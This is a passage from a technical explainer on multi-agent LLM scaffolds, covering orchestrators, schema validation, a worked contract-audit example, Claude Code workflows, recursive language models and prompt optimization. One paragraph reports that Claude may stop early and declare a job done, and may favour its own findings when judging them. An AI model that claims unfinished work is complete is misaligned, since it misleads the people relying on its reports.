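AOrchestra's gains are large with Gemini-3-Flash, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 they nearly disappear on Terminal-Bench and turn into a loss on SWE-Bench. Some of the advantage may also come from repeated attempts, since the orchestrator can start up to ten subagents in a single run. When Ruan and colleagues ran each scaffold three times on every SWE-Bench task with Gemini-3-Flash, AOrchestra solved 86% of the tasks at least once and the much simpler Mini-SWE solved 85%. AOrchestra cost $0.79 per GAIA task, compared with $0.07 for a single ReAct agent using the same model.

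Two further experiments give more evidence about the briefs. In the first, on 50 GAIA tasks, the researchers changed only the context that subagents received. They report average scores of 86% with no context, 84% with the orchestrator's whole history and 96% with a selection made by the orchestrator. But their scores by difficulty level imply totals of 42, 42 and 46 tasks out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context still did best, but its four-task lead could be due to chance.

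The second experiment kept Gemini-3-Flash as the subagent and replaced the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The GAIA score fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Training the small model on about 2,000 recorded runs raised the score to 68.5%. Since the subagents' model stayed the same, the differences must come from how the orchestrator divided the work, briefed the subagents and used their results.

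The orchestrator revised its briefs between attempts at one GAIA question, which was how many of the twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In the first brief, it suggested catalogue numbers that turned out to belong to unrelated works, so in the second it told the subagent not to use them. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noted that the snake's sleeves covered its hands, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth brief. After ten attempts, at a total cost of $3.06, the system gave the correct answer, 11.

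### Computing the prompt from earlier outputs

AOrchestra's scaffold inserts the history of earlier attempts into a template, which the orchestrator reads before writing the next brief. A program can also generate the next prompt without a model. In the audit, it could fill in a second template for every contract where the answer was "absent", asking the model to look again under headings such as "Records" and "Compliance".

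*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) goes furthest in the other direction by treating the model's reply as a program that builds the next prompt, which lets the model decide what to keep. GPT-5.4 often used a command that displays a tool's output temporarily and then drops it. Its runs used about a quarter as many tokens as runs with Codex CLI, an ordinary coding scaffold. However, the model may drop a detail that matters later and fail to fetch it again.

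### Checking the form of a reply

A program cannot count 500 paragraphs of prose, so the audit prompt asks for structured output. This schema goes with it:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "contract_id": {"type": "string"},
   "status": {"enum": ["present", "absent", "unclear"]},
   "quote": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "note": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["contract_id", "status", "quote", "note"],
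 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The "unclear" option gives the model an alternative to guessing. The `quote` field holds the words of the clause so that a program can search for them in the contract. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), who work for the legal software company Onit, also required each answer to include supporting text copied from the contract.

The first reply for contract 217 is malformed:

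```
{"contract_id": "C-217",
 "status": "present, but only for safety records",
 "quote": "The Customer may inspect the Supplier's safety records.",
 "note": ""}
```

This is valid JSON, but the status is not one of the three permitted values. The scaffold sends back the validation error, and the model then returns the same reply with the status "present". This reply passes validation, but the limit to safety records appears only in the quote, which the counting program does not interpret. The developer could prevent this by adding a "partial" status, or by saving rejected replies for someone to read.

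Anthropic's Claude Code uses the same kind of check in workflows, which are scripts that start many subagents. If a subagent's output still does not fit the schema after five attempts, the default limit, the call fails with an error that includes the last validation problem. Claude Code also refuses to start a subagent if it can prove that the schema contradicts itself, for example by both requiring and forbidding the same field.

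Retries need a limit because some will never succeed. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that six models produced valid JSON in only 51% of 210 attempts to extract data from documents, and in none of the attempts on company filings, which used a schema of 369 fields. Discarding invalid replies can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the same benchmark, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid replies, 80.4%, but only 37% of its replies were valid, and most of those came from the easiest type of document.

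Retrying a subagent can cause trouble unless the subagent only reads. If a Claude Code agent stalls, the software restarts it from the original prompt without a record of the first attempt, but any files the first attempt changed stay changed.

A reply that fits the schema can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text, images and audio, with the images and audio supplied as text. Across the three, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema, but only 79.8% of the values in them were exactly right. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the expected answer is "American". But some of the errors were invented details, as when one model listed an "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist".

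### When a reply is missing

The call for contract 342 hits a server error and returns nothing, so the list of results has a gap:

```
[ ...,
  {"contract_id": "C-341", "status": "present", ...},
  null,
  {"contract_id": "C-343", "status": "absent", ...},
  ... ]
```

Claude Code's workflows behave this way too. When a call fails in a batch, the run continues with `null` as the result, and Anthropic's example script ends with `.filter(Boolean)`, which deletes the nulls. The filter protects later steps that expect real data, but it also removes the only sign in the results that contract 342 is missing. If the program then counts the contracts with the status "absent", it leaves out contract 342, just as it would if the contract had an audit clause. To avoid this, the program should compare the IDs in the results with the original list of 500.

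Missing results are not a random sample either. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran four models three times each on 510 commercial contracts, and between 0.2% and 1.9% of the expected results never arrived. With one model, Qwen3-32B, five contracts failed in all three runs, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. Those five were only 8.6% of the contracts affected, so rerunning failed calls is worthwhile, but a few difficult documents will probably keep failing. If these are old or badly scanned, they may also be the contracts most likely to lack a modern clause.

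A subagent's reply can hide a failure. In the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, websites often blocked the models from opening a page. Single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, whereas an orchestrator sees only the subagent's final answer. The researchers then told subagents to report pages they could not open. On recent economic growth figures, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73% to 64%.

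### Merging 500 answers

After the retries, the program sorts the contracts like this:

| Outcome | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Present, and the quote appears in the contract | 419 |
| Absent | 58 |
| Unclear | 13 |
| Present, but the quote does not appear in the contract | 3 |
| Two replies that disagree | 1 |
| Still invalid after five attempts | 2 |
| No reply | 4 |
| **Total** | **500** |

The first two rows cover 477 contracts, and the other 23 are unresolved. If all 477 answers are right, between 58 and 81 contracts lack an audit clause.

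The contract has two replies because the first call was slow and the scaffold sent the prompt again. One reply was "present" and the other was "absent". A program that kept only the first reply for each contract would have hidden the disagreement. Removing duplicates by supplier name would do more damage, because if six suppliers each have two contracts among the 58, the list would shrink to 52.

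A model that summarizes the results could omit all 23 unresolved cases by writing "58 of 500 contracts lack an audit clause". It is safer to have ordinary code count the cases and the model only describe the finished table. Anthropic's research workflow for Claude Code keeps a separate category for unresolved cases. If its checking agents cannot check a claim, perhaps because of a server error, the final report lists the claim as unverified rather than refuted.

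The 58 may be wrong as well. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's test, GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and claimed to find 11.8% of those that were absent. Suppose the audit has the same error rates. If N is the number of settled contracts, A the number that really lack the clause, m the share of present clauses the model misses and f the share of absent clauses it claims to find, then the number it reports as absent is

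R = m(N − A) + (1 − f)A

and so

A = (R − mN) / (1 − m − f)

With R = 58 and N = 477, A is about 3. Even if all 477 contracts had an audit clause, the model would report about 55 of them as lacking one.

This is probably too pessimistic for the audit, because GPT-5.2 had to look for 41 types of clause at once. But the miss rate is not unusual. The five leading general models that Lincoln and colleagues tested on 24 contracts found 86% to 90% of the terms that lawyers had labelled. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models answered "no related clause" when there was one. The rate was about 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7% for GPT-4.1 and 31% for a compressed version of a small Qwen3 model. At a rate of 1%, the audit would wrongly report only about five clauses as absent.

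A model that rarely misses clauses may invent more of them. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's test, Gemini-3-Flash missed only 4.5% of the clauses that were present but claimed to find 19.1% of those that were absent. In the audit, each invented clause would cause the company to overlook a contract it is looking for. Searching for the quote catches made-up wording, but not a real passage that grants some other right.

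An "absent" answer has no quote to check, so someone should reread those 58 contracts and the 23 unresolved ones. A second model call could do the first pass, though it may miss the same clauses. A person should also read a random sample of the 419 contracts in the first row to estimate how many lack the clause after all.

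## Choosing what decides the next step: a fixed program, a model, or a program the model writes

In the contract audit, a program the developer had written in advance decided which call came next, and the model only answered one question at a time. The developer could instead have given all 500 contracts to an orchestrator and let it decide turn by turn what to delegate. Or a model could have written a program for this particular audit, which would then have run without that model. Anthropic distinguishes these arrangements by where the plan is held, which also explains much about how each one fails.

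| Arrangement | Where the plan is | Where intermediate results are | What can change the plan during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline written in advance | The developer's code | Program variables or files | Only branches the developer wrote |
| Orchestrator | The orchestrator's context window | The same context window | Any result the orchestrator reads |
| Script the model writes | Code written for this task | Script variables | Only branches the model wrote |

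### A pipeline written in advance

A pipeline suits work whose steps do not depend on what the input contains. Google's *ADK 2 Orchestration*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Development Kit (ADK), recommends a fixed graph if you can draw the flow before the input arrives. Each node in an ADK graph can be an agent, a tool, an ordinary function or a request for human input, and the edges determine what runs next.

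Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* says that such a graph gives more control, predictability and reliability than an agent guided only by a prompt. Google offers no measurements, but the audit shows why this could be so. A loop over 500 contracts visits all 500, and a developer can test every branch before using the program on real contracts.

OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that runs this kind of pipeline from a spreadsheet. The tool fills in a prompt template from the columns, starts one subagent per row and exports the results. Each subagent must report exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if a subagent ends without reporting. The exported file would therefore show that the reply for contract 342 was missing.

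Pipelines break on cases that the developer did not foresee. Some of the 13 "unclear" contracts in the audit may refer to a master agreement in another folder. A person would open it, but the program has no step for that. The developer can add a branch for master agreements, then another for scanned pages and another for contracts in German. Klopfenstein and Maddula (2026), in *ADK for Go 2.0*, argue that hand-written control flow becomes brittle once it has to classify, branch, retry, loop and wait for approvals, and they recommend using a graph instead. A graph makes the branches easier to read, but the developer still has to anticipate each case.

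### An orchestrator that delegates turn by turn

An orchestrator can react to anything it reads, including situations nobody planned for. If a subagent reports that contract 88 depends on a master agreement, the orchestrator can send another subagent to find that agreement.

*How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026) describes four sets of tools for this, each demanding more of the models than the one before.

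1. A single `call_agent` tool runs a subagent and returns its result, like any other tool.
2. Separate `spawn_agent` and `wait_agent` tools let the orchestrator start several subagents and do other work until it needs their results.
3. With messaging tools, subagents stay available. A researcher that collected sources for an article can later check the draft against them without reading them again.
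4. In a team, agents also message each other directly, and the orchestrator sees only what they report to it.

Schmid recommends starting with `call_agent`, which works even with small, cheap models, but the orchestrator cannot correct a subagent's misunderstanding until the result comes back. With persistent subagents, the orchestrator has to keep track of which one has what information, and Schmid estimated in May 2026 that leading models could manage about two to four of them. Agents in a team can message the wrong agent, wait for each other forever or edit the same file. Claude Code's version of teams is experimental and off by default.

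OpenAI's *Multi-agent* documents a hosted orchestrator, in beta, for the GPT-5.6 models. The orchestrator has six actions: start a subagent, message an agent, give a subagent more work, wait, interrupt an agent, and list all agents. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or on how many levels deep they can go. In Codex, subagents cannot start their own subagents by default, because OpenAI found that broad instructions to delegate can otherwise lead to repeated fan-out. If every agent started three others, a tree three levels deep would contain 39 subagents.

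The weak point is the context window, which has to hold both the plan and the results. If the orchestrator writes a 150-token brief for each of the 500 contracts and gets back 100 tokens each time, that adds 125,000 tokens to its context, 75,000 of which it has to write itself.

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three problems that grow as Claude works longer in a single window. Claude may stop early and declare the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to prefer its own findings when asked to judge them. It also drifts from the original goal, especially after the scaffold summarizes the record, because a summary can drop an instruction such as "don't do X". Anthropic doesn't report how often any of this happens.

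Keeping the plan outside the model's context helps with drift. Groth, a developer who runs a software company alone, uses one orchestrator per project, which does no building itself and keeps its current priorities in a pinned GitHub issue. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, reports 2,028 commits to one app in two weeks with this arrangement, compared with 363 from January to early September. Commits measure activity rather than value, and Groth used to work for a day or more before making one. Most of the increase came after Groth switched to Claude Opus 5.5 without changing the setup, and Groth credits the model.

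Parallel subagents work best when they mostly read. OpenAI advises more caution when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict. It also recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before.

### Calling tools from code

Some of an orchestrator's work needs no judgement. For example, an agent that retrieves 100 company filings and discards those from before 2024 only has to compare dates, but in an ordinary loop every filing enters its context window.

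OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an alternative in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools. In its example, the program requests a product's stock and demand at the same time. OpenAI runs the program in an isolated environment and pauses it while the developer's application looks up the two numbers, 42 in stock and 31 wanted. The program then calculates the shortage as max(31 − 42, 0) = 0 and returns one small JSON object. Only the program's output goes back to the model, so the same method would work for thousands of products without filling the context window.

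Rogo, a financial research company and OpenAI customer quoted in OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), found that this method matched the quality of its earlier results with 21% fewer input tokens. That is a modest reduction on an unspecified set of tasks, and it should be larger for tasks that discard more of what they retrieve.

Because the program has to process the results, OpenAI advises developers to describe each tool's output with a schema, and to have the model call a tool directly if its output is unpredictable. Direct calls are also better when each result should influence the next search or when an action needs approval.

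### Claude Code's dynamic workflows

Anthropic applied the same idea to subagents in late May 2026. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript program for the user's task, and Claude Code runs it in the background. The program can use three special functions. `agent()` starts one subagent, `pipeline()` runs the same steps for every item in a list, and `parallel()` starts several tasks at once and waits for all of them. A simplified script for the audit might look like this, leaving out the functions that fill in the prompts and build the final table:

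```
export const meta = {
  name: "audit-clauses",
  description: "Find contracts with no audit clause"}

const first = await pipeline(args, path =>
  agent(question(path), {schema: answer}))

const unsettled = args.filter((path, i) =>
  first[i] === null || first[i].status !== "present")

const second = await pipeline(unsettled, path => parallel([
  () => agent(searchUnder("Records", path), {schema: answer}),
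  () => agent(searchUnder("Compliance", path), {schema: answer})]))

return buildTable(args, first, second)
```

Here `args` is the list of 500 file paths. The script runs the audit question on each file, then selects every contract whose answer was missing or not "present". Two more subagents check each of those contracts, under different headings. Given the audit's counts, nearly 80 contracts would reach this step, adding about 155 calls. The 500 answers stay in the variable `first`, and Claude receives only the final table.

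A developer could have written this script too, but Claude writes it after seeing the request, so it can tailor the script to that request. Anthropic argues that workflows written in advance tend to be generic because they must cover every edge case. A user can also save a script that worked and rerun it as a command, which makes it a pipeline written in advance.

Anthropic describes six patterns that Claude combines in these scripts. Each one has a characteristic weakness.

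| Pattern | What the script does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and route | One agent identifies the type of task, and the script sends it to a suitable agent or model | An item sent down the wrong branch usually stays there |
| Fan out and combine | Separate agents handle the parts, and another merges the results | The merge waits for the slowest agent and can hide missing parts |
| Adversarial verification | A second agent tries to find fault with each result | Both agents may have the same blind spots |
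| Generate and filter | Agents propose many ideas, and a rubric or test removes the weak ones | A poor rubric keeps the wrong ideas |
| Tournament | Agents attempt the same task, and a judge compares the results in pairs | One wrong comparison can eliminate the best entry |
| Loop until done | The script starts new agents until a round finds nothing new | An unlucky round ends the search early, and a condition that never comes true doesn't end it at all |

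A tournament can also put a long list in order, such as 1,000 support tickets by severity. Anthropic recommends comparing tickets in pairs because models compare more reliably than they give absolute scores. Finding the most severe ticket by knockout takes 999 comparisons, while sorting the whole list with merge sort takes up to about 9,000. If the judge picks the right ticket 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the most severe ticket has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of winning ten knockout rounds. Sorting the tickets into a few broad groups first and comparing only those near the top takes fewer comparisons, and is close to another of Anthropic's suggestions.

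### Resuming, costs and a large example

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says that an interrupted job picks up where it left off, but according to the documentation, some finished work may be repeated. When Claude relaunches a script, Claude Code goes through the agents in the order they started. It returns saved results until it reaches an agent that failed, had not finished or now has a different prompt, and it reruns that agent. After a failure or a changed prompt, it also reruns every later agent, even those that had finished. For example, if agents A, B, C and D started in that order and B failed, Claude Code reuses only A's result.

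In the audit, if the call for contract 342 failed, a relaunch would repeat the calls for the 158 contracts after it. The script above avoids this by treating the missing answer as unsettled and checking the contract again in the second step.

Resuming this way works only if the script makes the same calls each time, so Claude Code blocks functions that read the clock or generate random numbers. A prompt that included the current time would differ on every run, making the saved results from that point on useless.

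The largest published example is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. One workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to state. Another translated every file, with hundreds of agents working in parallel and two reviewers per file. A loop then built and tested the program until both steps ran without errors. The port produced about 750,000 lines of Rust in eleven days and passed 99.8% of the existing tests, although it was not yet in production when Anthropic announced it. The project suited a workflow unusually well because the work divided neatly into files and a large test suite already existed.

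A script is weaker than an orchestrator when an unexpected problem appears early. Suppose half of the first 20 contracts are unreadable scans. An orchestrator would probably notice and change its approach, but the script would continue through the other 480 because the answers never enter Claude's context. As with a template, a mistake in the script's prompt also reaches every subagent. Anthropic suggests first trying a workflow on a small part of the task to estimate its cost, and this trial would also catch both problems. Claude can also split the job into several workflows, for example one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change, and check the results after each.

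Claude Code displays a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but it does not stop the run. The script can assign a cheaper model to the simpler stages. When many similar agents start together, Claude Code holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so the others can reuse the shared part of the prompt. Anthropic says most ordinary coding tasks do not need this much computing or a panel of five reviewers.

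### What other scaffolds offer

OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service that combines an orchestrator with tool calls made from code. OpenAI hosts the scaffold behind Codex, which is open source, and developers choose the model, the tools and the number of subagents that can run at once. The service entered public beta in September.

Google's ADK also has "dynamic workflows", but the developer writes the code for them. Google recommends them for loops, conditions and recursion that are hard to draw as a graph. A resumed workflow skips the steps that succeeded. ADK also has ready-made agents that run steps in sequence, in parallel or in a loop, and a "collaborative" mode for when the developer knows which agents are on the team but the request determines which of them to use.

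Open-source scaffolds now routinely delegate to subagents. Willison (2026) lists OpenCode, Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI among those that support this, along with the editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor.

### Recursive Language Models

Dynamic workflows put the plan and the results into code, but the user's request still goes into Claude's context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, move the request out as well. Their scaffold stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code that reads parts of it and calls models on the pieces. From outside, the system looks like an ordinary model. The algorithm has eight lines, in slightly simplified form:

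```
1  state = start_python(prompt = P)
2  add the function sub_model to state
3  history = [facts about state]
4  repeat:
5      code = model(history)
6      state, printed = run(code, state)
7      history = history + code + facts about printed
8      if state contains Final: return Final
```

Line 1 starts a Python session in which the variable `prompt` contains the user's text P, which may be millions of tokens long. Line 2 adds a function that sends any text to a model and returns the reply. Line 3 starts the record with only a few facts, such as the length of P, its opening words and how to read the rest.

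The loop starts at line 4. In line 5, the model reads the record and writes code, perhaps to print the first 2,000 characters or to call `sub_model` on every chapter. Line 6 runs that code. The session keeps its variables from one turn to the next, so results accumulate there. Line 7 adds the code to the record, along with the length of its output and only the beginning of that output. Line 8 ends the loop once the code has set a variable called `Final`, whose value becomes the answer.

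Line 7 keeps the record short. If the scaffold limits each turn to c tokens and the context window holds K tokens, the model has at most K/c turns. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would allow 136 turns of 2,000 tokens each. But one turn can start any number of sub-calls, so the amount of text the system can process does not depend on K.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a scaffold that also has code, search and sub-calls but puts P directly into the context window, so P has to fit. The model also has to write out the final answer itself, which limits the answer's length. Code cannot make sub-calls in this scaffold, so the model must write each request itself. It can delegate a few tasks this way, but not one for every line of a long document.

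### Labelling 1,000 entries and comparing every pair

Suppose the prompt contains 1,000 numbered questions, and the user wants every pair in which one question asks about a person and the other about a place. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a model judged one pair per second, one after another, it would need nearly six days. But only the labels need a model, and there are 1,000 of those, so the model can write this:

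```
labels = []
for start in range(0, 1000, 20):
    batch = entries[start:start + 20]
    reply = sub_model(label_request(batch)).splitlines()
    assert len(reply) == 20
    labels += reply

pairs = []
for a in range(1000):
    for b in range(a + 1, 1000):
        if {labels[a], labels[b]} == {"person", "place"}:
            pairs.append((a, b))
Final = pairs
```

The first loop makes 50 calls with 20 questions each, and each call returns one label per line. The second loop compares all 499,500 pairs in well under a second. If 200 questions are about people and 150 about places, the answer contains 30,000 pairs, far more than a model could reliably write out.

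Without the `assert` line, if one call returned only 19 labels, every later label would move up one position, and most of the answer would be wrong with no error raised. With it, the code stops and the model receives the error. This kind of check can't catch a wrong label, though, and each wrong label affects many pairs. If the model labels one place as "other", 200 pairs disappear. If it gets 95% of the labels right, it finds only about 90% of the true pairs (0.95²).

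The batch size balances cost against accuracy. A single call with all 1,000 questions would be cheap, but models get less accurate as prompts grow. One call per question would cost more because each call repeats the instructions. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning against excessive sub-calls for the open model Qwen3-Coder, which otherwise made thousands of them for basic tasks.

### How well it works

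Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. OOLONG gives a model a long list of questions and asks something whose answer depends on the type of nearly every question. OOLONG-Pairs asks for pairs, as in the example above. The OOLONG prompts were about 131,000 tokens long and the OOLONG-Pairs prompts about 32,000, so both fitted easily into GPT-5's window. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, the sub-calls are ordinary model calls, and at greater depths they can open Python sessions and make sub-calls of their own. The figures in brackets are average costs per task.

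| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Code agent with sub-calls | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On OOLONG-Pairs, the gain over GPT-5 alone is too large to be chance, even with only 20 queries. Much of the gain comes from storing the prompt in a variable, since the version without sub-calls beat the code agent that had them. Sub-calls matter more on OOLONG, where the version without them did worse than GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues observed that without sub-calls the model had to guess the labels from keywords.

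The OOLONG result is less certain. The rise from 44 to 56 amounts to about six of the 50 tasks, at three times the cost. The median recursive run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

When the task is mostly to find the right documents, recursion may add little. On BrowseComp-Plus, where each question comes with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, the recursive system scored 91.3 at depth 1. OpenCode scored 94.0 when the documents were in a file. Without that file it scored 0, because the documents did not fit in its context window.

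Recursion can lower a model's scores if the model splits up the problem badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2's overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6 with the recursive scaffold, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0.

### Whether deeper recursion helps

Greater depth helped GPT-5, but it lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes many more of them than GPT-5, and its sub-calls make them too when they write code. Depth did raise Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus, from 44.7 to 68.0, so these errors don't always outweigh the benefit. Training a model to work recursively can reduce the errors.

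*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment in March with two other open models. In S-NIAH, a model must find one phrase hidden in a long, unrelated text.

| Model and test | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

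The only improvement over a model alone is DeepSeek's on OOLONG, and it is partly an artefact of formatting. Wang found that in the run where DeepSeek scored 0, it had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format. Greater depth also slowed DeepSeek, which took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH task alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

In one failure, DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, but it ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. In another, Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would have printed its answer, instead of the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues had seen models similarly submit a plan as the final answer.

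Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but the evidence is thin because each score comes from a single run of 20 tasks. On OOLONG, the drop from depth 1 to depth 2 is less than two tasks for DeepSeek and exactly one for Kimi K2. The evidence against using recursion where a model doesn't need it is stronger. Kimi K2 handled OOLONG prompts of at most 65,536 tokens well alone, but its score fell by more than 26 points at depth 1.

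In theory, deeper recursion should help. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) compares models whose active context holds S tokens, where S is at least the length of the input. A model that can call itself to any depth can solve every problem a computer can solve in 2^O(S) steps, which grows exponentially with S. A model that works in one context and summarizes as it goes can solve only problems that need memory roughly proportional to S. Recursion to a fixed depth is enough to match the summarizing model.

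The theorem shows what a suitable model could do with unlimited time and no mistakes. The method it describes may need an exponential number of nested calls, and it doesn't shorten the input that a call has to read, so it doesn't help with a search like S-NIAH. Real models also make mistakes at every level. If each call handles its code and format correctly 95% of the time, a chain of ten nested calls is error-free only about 60% of the time.

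## Improving prompts and scaffolds automatically

When nested calls fail too often, developers have to work out whether the cause is a prompt, the scaffold's code or the model itself. They have mostly done this by reading failed runs and editing whatever looked wrong. Software can now do much of this work if it has a set of example tasks and a way to score the results. For the contract audit, a lawyer might label 150 contracts, and the score would be the share that the system labels the same way. The software can then change the wording of the prompts, the code of the scaffold, or the weights of the model that directs the others.

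### Rewriting prompts from failed runs

The first prompt optimizers generated many prompts and kept the ones that scored well. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) summarizes the main steps. APE showed a model some solved examples, asked it for instructions that fitted them, and kept the highest-scoring ones. OPRO showed the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. DSPy extended the idea to programs with several model calls and collected worked examples to put in the prompt for each call.

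A score shows that a prompt did badly but not why, so *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model that rewrites prompts a record of what happened in each run. The optimizer changes only prompts and works on any system made of one or more model calls ("modules" in the paper).

1. The developer supplies a system with simple prompts, some example tasks, and a scoring function that returns written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, along with each score. The optimizer sets some of the tasks aside for comparing candidates and runs the starting system on them.
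2. It picks one candidate system from its pool, and one module of that system.
3. It runs the candidate on a few of the other tasks and records what the module received, how it reasoned and what it returned.
4. A model reads the module's current prompt, these records and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
5. The optimizer runs the changed system on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, the new system joins the pool, and the optimizer runs it on all the tasks set aside in step 1.
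6. The optimizer repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget of runs, then returns the candidate with the best average on the tasks set aside.

Step 2 can pick a candidate that has a low average but does best on some contracts. Suppose prompt 1 is right about contracts A, B and C, prompt 2 about A and B, and prompt 3 only about D. GEPA skips prompt 2 because prompt 1 does at least as well on every contract. It then picks prompt 1 three times out of four and prompt 3 one time in four, in proportion to the number of contracts on which each does best. Prompt 3 is poor overall but may contain the instruction that contract D needs. On four benchmarks, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimizer always rewrote the candidate with the best average.

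One of the test systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into long instructions for finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

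Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, starting both from the small model Qwen3 8B. GRPO has a model attempt each task several times, then adjusts the model's weights towards the attempts that scored above the group's average. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
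| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beats GRPO by 6 points on average, with about a sixth of the runs. Agrawal and colleagues' figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that benchmark, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast either method learns. The large gains are on the two search tasks, where the one-line starting prompt left a lot to add. In mathematics, GEPA barely beat GRPO on one test and lost on the other.

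A tuned prompt is also easier to reuse on another model than tuned weights. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written with GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### What the rewriting model should read

GEPA shows its rewriting model the results of all the sampled tasks, both successes and failures. Zhou and Cheng tested nine alternatives on five benchmarks. They used a similar search method, and Qwen3.5-9B both did the tasks and rewrote the prompts. They tried showing the rewriting model only failures, a balanced mix, or no examples, and also varied how the optimizer chose among the new prompts.

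Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points. Most of it came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 1.5 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell by about 3 points. The new prompt corrected 26% of the answers that had been wrong, but 20% of those that had been right became wrong. Because about two thirds had been right, more answers became wrong than were corrected.

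A balanced mix did almost as well on average (7.5 points) and ranked higher across the benchmarks. With no examples, the rewriting model often improved on the starting prompt, but the final prompts gained only 1.4 points. No method was best on every benchmark, and some of the differences are noise. For example, the highest GPQA score, 66.4%, came from a run that kept the starting prompt, and the same prompt scored 65.3% when the researchers tested it separately.

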